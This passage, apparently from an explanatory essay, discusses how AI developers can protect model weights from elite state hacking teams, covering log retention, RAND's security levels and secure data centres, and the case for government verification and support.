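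A developer facing elite teams has to assume that they will break into some device at the edge of its network through a flaw nobody knew about. It can then try to stop them from getting any further. The Chinese cases suggest starting with logs. The developer should keep them for well over a year, because many BRICKSTORM victims' logs had expired before the investigation, and copy them off each device quickly, because both Salt Typhoon and UNC5221 deleted logs. An alert like the State Department's can then detect intruders even if nobody knows the flaw they used.

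The top security levels require different buildings and ways of working. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running trained models, with strictly separated systems and data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. Their limited connections and fixed software would be awkward for a company that changes its products every few weeks. Protecting insights at the highest levels could mean shielded rooms, government-style background checks and restrictions on researchers' travel. Rosen recommends isolated systems, stricter supply-chain controls and less access for employees, which would also slow development.

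No developer has a strong commercial reason to accept such delays while its competitors carry on without them. Anne Neuberger, formerly of the NSA and the White House, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries found that successful regimes also need someone to verify compliance and the power to enforce it. Verification would have the more immediate benefit, because an inspector with access to the systems could settle whether Anthropic is at SL3, which RAND and the company cannot resolve in public without helping attackers.

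Government could also provide help that companies cannot buy. Rosen wants companies to see classified threat assessments, which might show how often elite teams really try to break in. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5, partly because AI will make less well-funded attackers more capable.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may one day need the two highest security levels to begin planning buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now, even if completion is years away. A developer that waits for evidence of an elite team in its network will start building only after its model weights have been stolen.
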